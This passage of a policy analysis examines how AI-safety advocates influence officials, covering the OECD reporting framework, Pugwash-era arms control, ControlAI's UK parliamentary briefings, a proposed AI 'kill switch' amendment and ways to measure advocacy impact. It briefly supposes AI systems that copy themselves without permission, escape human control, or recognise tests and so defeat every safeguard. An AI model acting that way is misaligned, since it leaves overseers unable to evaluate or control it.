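Version 2.0 has no question about protecting whistleblowers. The closest is a question on staff training that gives "confidential channels to report concerns" as an example. A fuller question may have been dropped during negotiations, or Segerie may be counting this phrase.

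The documents also don't show who suggested the threshold question. The OECD (2026) says it refined the new version through a pilot with organisations from seven countries and with input from individual experts, whom it doesn't name. This is compatible with Segerie's account and with several others.

The new question is a modest gain, because an organisation without formal thresholds can describe how it makes decisions instead, and nothing happens to one that doesn't answer. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Anthropic or Google. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records 25 reports from the first round.

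The other example is the UNESCO report on red lines. CeSIA says it wrote the report's missing section on how AI systems behave, which would cover a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission but not a ban on using AI for mass surveillance.

Segerie wrote in mid-2026 that the UNESCO section would soon be public, so his word was then the only evidence for it. The idea wasn't new, since the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) had called for limits on AI behaviour more than a year earlier. If the account is right, CeSIA contributed by noticing that the draft left the idea out and having the text ready.

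### When to bring in a larger group

A meeting of twenty officials is more useful once a few of them have a draft and know that they agree. The others then see several colleagues from different departments support a specific measure. If the researcher brings all twenty together at the start, they may only see that everyone else is calm and feel reassured.

The Saudi experiment suggests a quicker method. The organisers could survey all twenty officials anonymously before the meeting and, if fourteen favour testing, open by announcing that number. But if only four did, the announcement would make the lack of support common knowledge. Holding private conversations first would give the organisers a fair idea of how many supporters to expect.

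There can also be other reasons to hold a large meeting early. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session on red lines at the Athens Roundtable with 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. In small facilitated groups, they discussed which risks nobody should ever permit and whether anyone could enforce such limits. Few of them could have met all the others one-on-one. People who weren't there could also learn from the published report that the discussion had taken place.

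### Pugwash and nuclear arms control

Nuclear arms control is one of the best-studied cases in which private contacts may have led governments to a shared strategy. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met privately and as individuals in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Later conferences kept the village's name. Many participants also advised their governments. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

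*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American arms control experts as an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who understand a problem in the same way, broadly agree on what to do, and have enough standing for policymakers to listen. In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists at RAND, Harvard and MIT developed the idea that two enemies could make war less likely by limiting certain weapons, even if neither disarmed.

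Their least intuitive conclusion was that defences against missiles could be dangerous. If one side could stop most of the missiles fired in retaliation, it might be tempted to attack first, and the other side would build more missiles so that some got through. According to Adler, members of the community took these ideas into the Kennedy administration, and Soviet experts then learned of them through Pugwash and similar contacts. The two governments therefore shared some concepts when they began to negotiate.

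Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows the Soviet side through archives, memoirs and interviews. A paper by the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, but it did not persuade the Soviet participants. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems when American leaders raised the subject at a summit. But some Soviet scientists had come to accept the argument and made it at home. In 1972, eight years after the paper, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side only two defended sites.

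Evangelista argues that the political system affected what the scientists could achieve. Soviet leaders were hard to reach, but a leader who accepted an idea could act on it quickly. The United States had many more people to approach and many more who could block a policy. Segerie makes a similar comparison between a few French advisers and a large legislature.

An earlier episode shows how private contact can go wrong. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed using sealed automatic stations, known as "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. By December the idea had reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had privately said that two to four inspections would be enough, but Kennedy replied that the negotiator had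 mentioned eight to ten. Their different accounts of that conversation made it harder to agree. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests and so needed no inspections.

The scientists' influence is hard to measure. Missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, and both governments wanted better relations by 1972, so they might have limited the systems anyway. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, so the leadership may have used them to deliver messages it had already decided on. Wiesner would have advised Kennedy whether or not he had gone to Moscow. Evangelista shows that Soviet scientists heard an argument before they made it at home, which is better evidence than most accounts of influence offer, but it doesn't establish what would have happened without Pugwash. Historians also have more reason to study unofficial talks that preceded a treaty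 than those that produced no result.

People concerned about AI have begun to hold similar talks. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives. They spoke at two formal conferences, but say some of the most substantive conversations took place in hallways, over meals and in side meetings. Kelly had served on the US National Security Council staff and Beall had worked on AI at the Pentagon, so, like many Pugwash scientists, both knew their own government well. They report finding a basis for further dialogue, and little more could be expected from a six-day trip.

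### Asking only for what is already acceptable

An outsider who works closely with officials may gradually stop asking for anything difficult. Suppose CeSIA sends an adviser ten recommendations and the adviser uses the three mildest. CeSIA may then be tempted to send ten mild ones next time, even though nobody has told it to lower its demands. If the adviser uses more of them, CeSIA's results will appear to improve.

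One of Segerie's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour objects that officials cite what they already found acceptable. Segerie takes the objection seriously, and says that insiders pursue the best outcome within easy reach while outsiders aim for the best one possible.

He replies that small measures can pass. He thinks campaigners who demand a moratorium sometimes neglect modest requests, such as transparency or mandatory incident reporting, that would be a real improvement. He has made both kinds of request himself. He initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent figures signed and which asked governments to agree binding limits by the end of 2026. Four months before the deadline, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no such agreement existed.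 The OECD's threshold question was already in use by then, and it was far easier to get because it binds nobody.

The value of small measures depends partly on whether they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a government has three safeguards that each miss one dangerous model in five. If their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous model in 125 gets past all three. But if a model can recognise when people are testing it, that skill may defeat every safeguard, and one in five still gets through. Segerie accepts this problem. He expects audits, liability rules and release thresholds to fail for fairly different reasons, but is less sure about technical safeguards. His best argument for small measures is that a new safeguard may catch an AI system misbehaving, and that the evidence would make officials willing to do more.

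A small measure could also have the opposite effect if officials conclude that they have dealt with the problem. The outsider can make this less likely by saying what each measure leaves unsolved. For example, the outsider could tell the official that the threshold question shows which companies have set a limit but doesn't stop any company from crossing one.

It also helps if the outsider writes down, before the first meeting, which measures they think the risk requires, including those that no official would accept today. Once a year, a colleague who doesn't know the officials can compare that list with what the outsider has actually requested. If the measures officials would resist have disappeared from the requests, the outsider should be able to name the fact or argument that changed their mind, and not just say that asking would have been awkward.

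## Judging whether the relationships change decisions

A researcher can make difficult requests for a year without learning whether any official has acted on them, since officials seldom volunteer this information. Civil servants may be even more polite than the parliamentarians García Martínez met, because listening to outsiders is part of their job and thanking them warmly is the easiest way to end a meeting.

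### Signs that cost the official something

The safer test is what an official does and how much effort or risk it involves. García Martínez looks for parliamentarians who support the campaign publicly, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event in parliament.

A civil servant who makes an introduction puts their reputation at risk, and a draft they share can leak. Getting a director to accept a changed sentence uses up goodwill that the civil servant could have used for something else. A politician who makes a public statement may have to defend it to journalists and party managers, just as a civil servant who brings up AI risk in a meeting may have to defend it to colleagues who disagree.

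Any of these signs can mislead. Some people make introductions to get rid of a visitor. The draft may have gone to forty organisations, and the director may have wanted the new sentence anyway. So the outsider should ask what else could explain each sign, and should never request a favour just to see whether the official will do it.

By contrast, long meetings, quick replies and accepted lunch invitations show only that the official doesn't mind the company.

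### What ControlAI did in the UK

ControlAI's campaign is the best-documented attempt to win over politicians on AI risk in private meetings. Its staff offered each parliamentarian a briefing of about 45 minutes and asked them to support the campaign's public statement. The statement cites the experts' warning about extinction and describes superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. Its supporters ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

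By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staffers alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures the rest. According to lgonza and a co-author, 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May, 93 of them at Westminster.

In May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers who had met ControlAI supported the statement. A year later, the overall rate was 48.5%. If the first 70 briefings produced about 23 supporters and all 160 or so produced about 78, then about 60% of the later briefings produced a supporter. ControlAI's staff had presumably become better at explaining the risk. But supporters were also introducing colleagues who may already have been sympathetic, and politicians in 2026 could see dozens of familiar names on the list before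 signing.

By the same arithmetic, the briefings don't account for every signature. Even if all 160 meetings were first briefings, 48.5% of them is 78, which leaves about 47 people who signed some other way, for example by email or before their meeting began. lgonza's post attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

About three people worked on the UK briefings. Over the 16 months from December 2024 that is four staff-years, or 31 signatories per staff-year. The figure changes a good deal with the assumptions:

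| What is counted | Staff-years | Signatories per staff-year |
|---|---|---|
| All 125 signatories, three staff, from December 2024 | 4 | 31 |
| The same, from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began | 5 | 25 |
| Only the 78 or so who signed after a briefing | 4 | 20 |
| All 125, counting ControlAI's whole staff of 9 to 15 | 12 to 20 | 6 to 10 |

The last row understates how effective the briefings were, because some of those people worked on other countries or on publicity that had other purposes. The first row overstates it, because publicity and the tool for emailing MPs probably made the briefings easier. Every row counts a parliamentarian who signs and forgets about it the same as one who spends the next year drafting a bill, so none of them shows how much a signature matters.

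The published totals for 2026 don't show the faster growth that García Martínez describes after the first 40 or 50 supporters. Andrea (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, reports more than 110 supporters up to January. The total reached 125 in early May, so at most 15 more signed in about three months, compared with nearly eight a month until then. The staff may have moved from collecting names to working on legislation, which would be a sensible use of their time.

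The campaign is weak evidence that monthly lunches with civil servants change decisions. It consisted of structured briefings for legislators, usually by two visitors with a prepared explanation and a request, and few of the briefings were follow-ups.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. The table uses their estimates of how many people each campaign had working on parliament. The last column divides the number of supporters by the resulting staff-years.

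| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Per parliamentary staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians in 16 months | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians in 5.5 years | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs in a year | 17 to 29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 in 3 years | 8 to 33 |
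| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 6 to 12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Accepted broad principles | 130 at its peak, after 15 years | 2 to 3 |
| Results UK | Joined all-party groups | 375 over 40 years | 1 to 2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge | 1,152 local councillors in 2 months | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote | Made a voting pledge | 223,737 voters in a year | Not comparable |

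ControlAI does well, but on these figures Zero Hour may have been just as efficient. The People's Pledge recruited MPs faster, at 87 a year against roughly 35 for ControlAI. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were MPs.

ControlAI campaigned on the least familiar subject, which counts in its favour. Zero Hour started after parliament had declared a climate emergency, and polls showed majority support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. A fair comparison would have to allow for this, but nobody knows by how much.

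The requests differed too. lgonza's post rates both ControlAI's statement and Zero Hour's bill as highly demanding, but a Labour MP probably risks less by asking a Labour government to keep a promise than by backing a particular bill. The two writers, who have ties to ControlAI, chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns. There is also no control group of similar parliamentarians whom ControlAI did not approach.

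The Big Ask is the most useful comparison for judging what happens after people sign. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after that campaign began, and the bill became law two years later. By a similar point, ControlAI's supporters had secured two debates in the House of Lords, but the government had not adopted their proposal. This isn't surprising, since ControlAI had held about one meeting with a minister.

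### The emergency powers amendment

On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text. It would have let the government take powers to shut down a data centre or an AI system during an emergency that threatened, for example, severe and large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. Every six months, ministers would have had to report to parliament on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

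Eleven MPs backed Sobel's amendment for an AI "kill switch", but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. When the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, MPs voted down three other amendments and passed it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists no vote on Sobel's amendment. In September, members of the House of Lords were still calling for a "kill switch", Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

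The government then proposed its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October and gives its purpose as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), apparently discussing the same proposal in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers could inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. On 24 November, MPs considered changes to the bill from the Lords (Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026)).

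ControlAI could reasonably hope that it helped bring this about. But the government's proposal, as described, is about inspecting companies and learning from incidents, while Sobel's was mainly about shutting systems down. A different amendment debated in June seems closer. It would have required technical information about incidents involving AI to be sent to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours. To claim credit, ControlAI would need more specific evidence, such as an official's account of where the idea came from.

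On 8 September Sobel asked parliament for much more by introducing a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligent AI. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, urged the prime minister to support it. The government refused. At least for Labour MPs, backing a bill that their own government opposes is riskier than signing the earlier statement, so it is a stronger sign of support. Some of the 70 may not have signed that statement, but if all of them did, about three quarters of its 93 Westminster signatories have gone further.

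### Canada and the United States

Since ControlAI's one employee in Canada began meeting lawmakers, parliamentary committees there have held several hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea, who testified at them along with other members of the AI safety community, credits ControlAI's work for the hearings. A hearing takes up scarce committee time, so it is a better sign than a friendly meeting that the relationships are changing decisions, but it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

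Congress has been slower. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members and staff since mid-2025, and according to lgonza's post, 18 members of Congress had been briefed by May 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, pausing the development of advanced AI and creating a federal department for AI (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)).

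This may not be a second success for the briefings. ControlAI had little more than one full-time person working on Congress, and a ban was proposed in both countries within the same month, which suggests that something else was affecting politicians in both places.

### News, incidents and public concern

The news is an obvious alternative explanation for this political action. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* does the same for the American bill. The British letter also followed an extinction warning from someone inside Anthropic, which International Business Times UK included in the headline of *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

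García Martínez also names two outside causes. Sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and the speed of AI development made the subject feel more immediate.

Dates can rule out some of these explanations. Sobel proposed the amendment in March, before Anthropic gave selected companies access to its Mythos model. Computer Weekly discusses the amendment in the context of worry about Mythos, but the model can't explain why Sobel proposed it. It may explain some of the later attention.

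News and briefings may also reinforce each other. An MP alarmed by a headline is more likely to accept a meeting, and a briefed MP is more likely to notice the headline. If so, credit can't be divided between them as if their effects simply added up. It is more useful to estimate how much less would have happened without the briefings.

ControlAI could partly answer this by publishing how many of the September signatories it had briefed, and when. If the news was the main reason parliamentarians signed, those ControlAI had never met should have signed at about the same rate as those it had. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that the briefings made the difference, since people who accept briefings are more interested to begin with.

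### The Center for AI Policy

Whether relationships appear to change decisions depends heavily on what one counts, as the Center for AI Policy's work illustrates. In about two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers. They also ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers and publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Three of the offices sponsoring those bills quoted the Center in their press releases.

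Its most concrete results were the edits that three offices accepted. One edit gave a safety office more powers, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. That is one set of accepted edits for every 135 meetings, though many of those meetings had other aims.

ControlAI's record is stronger when measured by public supporters, though the Center's may be stronger when measured by changes to the text of draft bills. Neither group had produced a law that clearly reduces catastrophic risk.

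The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. That isn't good evidence that its meetings failed, since funders had other reasons to doubt it. A former employee thinks it hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs, and two founding members left early amid disagreements about direction. The former employee also thinks funders demand too much of advocacy groups and prefer research, and says nobody really knows what effect the Center had.

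That answer was honest, but it came too late to help. The Center might have known more after 406 meetings if it had written down from the start what it expected each office to do, then checked whether it did.

### Testing the work with a control group

A randomised trial can answer the question neither group could. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley et al., 2021) reports a trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that connects researchers with congressional offices working on child and family policy. The programme starts from what an office is working on and finds researchers who can help, much as Segerie's useful assistant does.

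Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned both congressional offices and researchers to take part or to serve as controls. Afterwards, the participating offices valued research more as a way of understanding issues than the control offices did, and the bills they introduced made more use of research. The researchers who took part learned more about policy and became more involved in it.

This is better evidence for being useful to offices than anything from the AI campaigns, because the control offices faced the same news and the same elections. The finding about bills matters most, since staffers may say they value research to please the researchers who helped them. However, a bill can use research and still be bad, and most bills never pass. Congress also already works on child and family policy, whereas an AI researcher may first have to persuade an office that losing control of AI deserves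 any of its time.

An AI safety group could run a similar trial fairly cheaply. A group that plans to contact every lawmaker can't reach them all in the first month, so it could contact them in random order. Suppose it contacts 200 lawmakers now and another 200 in six months. Just before contacting the second 200, it counts how many lawmakers in each set have brought up in parliament the risk of losing control of AI.

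If 4 of the 200 lawmakers in the waiting group (2%) and 16 of the 200 in the first group (8%) had done so, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rates were 2% and 8%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The analysis must include everyone the organizers tried to contact, even those who never replied. Otherwise it would compare interested lawmakers in the first group with a mix of interested and uninterested lawmakers in the waiting group. If briefed lawmakers talk to colleagues who are still waiting, as Zelizer's studies suggest they might, the trial will understate the effect.

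Random order isn't practical with four French advisers or a single team in a ministry. With so few people, the best method is to trace one decision closely. The outsider keeps dated copies of what they sent, compares the official text before and after, and asks the people involved where the change came from. An unusual phrase that appears in both documents is some evidence of influence, although the official and the outsider may both have taken it from a third source.

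A civil servant is likely to be generous when the researcher who did the work asks whether it was useful, so it helps if a colleague asks instead. The colleague could ask, "Where did this question in the guidance come from?" and not mention the researcher until the civil servant has answered.

### One page for each decision

An organisation can do most of this with one page for each decision it hopes to influence. It should fill in the first half before the first meeting, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected whatever happened. The example continues the case of the London civil servant who drafts guidance on testing AI agents.

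| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Whether the guidance, due in September, will ask if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Who decides | The director, on the civil servant's draft |
| Text at the start | Asks suppliers to test agents before use, and doesn't mention models that recognise tests |
| Forecast, written in January | 10% chance of the change without our help, 25% with it |
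| Acts that cost the official something | March: spent an hour with the engineer we suggested. September: put our question to the director. |
| Text at the end | October: includes a shorter version of the question |
| Other possible causes | The engineer had seen the problem before. A newspaper wrote about it in August. |
| What a colleague learned | December: the engineer raised the problem first, but the team used our wording |
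| Our time | 5.5 hours of meetings and about 30 hours of other work |
| Judgement | We probably helped. The engineer deserves much of the credit. |
| Next check | March: have any suppliers answered the question? |

The last row matters because a question hasn't made anyone safer if no supplier answers it. The page leaves out the civil servant's complaints about the director.

The forecasts also give a rough estimate of how many hours each extra change takes. If each relationship raises the chance of a change from 10% to 25%, ten of them would be expected to produce 1.5 extra changes for about 355 hours of work, or about 240 hours per change. If that seems too long to spend on one question in one guidance document, the group should pick more important decisions.

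After a year or two, the group can check its forecasts. If it gave each of twenty decisions a 25% chance of going its way and only one did, it was probably too optimistic. If ten did, the changes may have been coming anyway, in which case its 10% estimate of the chance without the relationships was too low.

### When to stop

The group should set its limits early, before anyone has a friendship to protect. A reasonable limit for one official is six months or three meetings in which the official has done nothing that took effort or carried risk. After that, the researcher should finish any promised work and then send only an occasional note. The limit can be longer if the official has had nothing to decide, and shorter if the deadline for the decision has passed.

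Judging the whole approach takes longer. If each relationship raises the chance that a decision changes by 15 percentage points, ten relationships would still produce no extra change about 20% of the time. With twenty, that would happen only about 4% of the time. So a group shouldn't give up after a few failures, but if it sees no extra change after twenty well-chosen decisions, it should move its staff to other work.

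Segerie would object that some relationships become useful only in a crisis, when officials need someone to call. That can be true, but the same argument could justify any number of meetings that never affect a decision. A group that makes this argument should write down which crisis it has in mind, what the official could do in it and what advice it would have ready. Two short meetings a year may be enough to keep such a contact.

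Some reasons to end a relationship apply whether or not it changes decisions. The researcher should end it if the official wants to keep the meetings off a required record, or if the group finds it has been softening its advice to keep access. The group should also hand the contact over if another organisation knows more about the official's current problem, even if the official would rather keep meeting the researcher.
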